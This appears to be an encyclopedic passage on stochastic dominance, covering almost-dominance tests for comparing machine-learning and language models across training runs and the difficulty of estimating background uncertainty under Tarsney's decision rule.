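Researchers also use stochastic dominance to judge whether one model is better than another. A neural network's performance varies between training runs, so comparing models by a single score each can mislead. *deep-significance* (2022) provides a software package that tests for almost stochastic dominance between two sets of scores. A violation of 0 means that the first model fully dominates, 0.5 means that neither ranks above the other, and 1 means that the second model fully dominates.

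*Kompetencer* (2022), a study of software that classifies skills in Danish job advertisements, used the test to compare models with five training runs each. That is very little data for comparing whole distributions, because five runs determine a distribution function only to within about 0.61 under the Dvoretzky–Kiefer–Wolfowitz bound.

*Risk Aware Benchmarking of Large Language Models* ranks language models by testing every pair for almost dominance, resampling the data to estimate the uncertainty, and counting each model's wins. This gives a complete ranking, but adding a new model can change the order of two others. *Multivariate Stochastic Dominance via Optimal Transport and Applications to Models Benchmarking* (Rioux, Nitsure and colleagues, 2024) extends the test to models scored on several measures and accounts for how the scores vary together.

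### Estimating the background

To use background uncertainty in Tarsney's rule, an agent has to know how the background is distributed. An investor can estimate this from data on earnings and house prices. But someone who cares about the total value of the universe has only one universe to observe, so they have to get the distribution from a model or a prior.

Even a large sample of the background would not settle whether a gamble dominates declining, because dominance depends on the background's extreme tails. Suppose the background is normal with a standard deviation of 3,500. A gamble that wins 2 or loses 1 at even odds doesn't dominate declining with this or any other normal background. But here the condition for dominance fails only for totals more than about 1,680 standard deviations below the mean, which have a probability below 10^−600,000. If we give one billionth of the background's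 probability to a Laplace distribution with a scale of 3,500, the gamble dominates. No one could distinguish these two backgrounds with a realistic amount of data, yet the rule requires the agent to accept the gamble only with the second.

An engineer would sensibly ignore a violation with a probability of 10^−600,000, but doing so adds a form of truncation to a rule whose main attraction was that it needed no threshold. The engineer would also have to decide how large a violation to ignore and whether the background is independent of the agent's options. Observing the background alone can't establish that independence.
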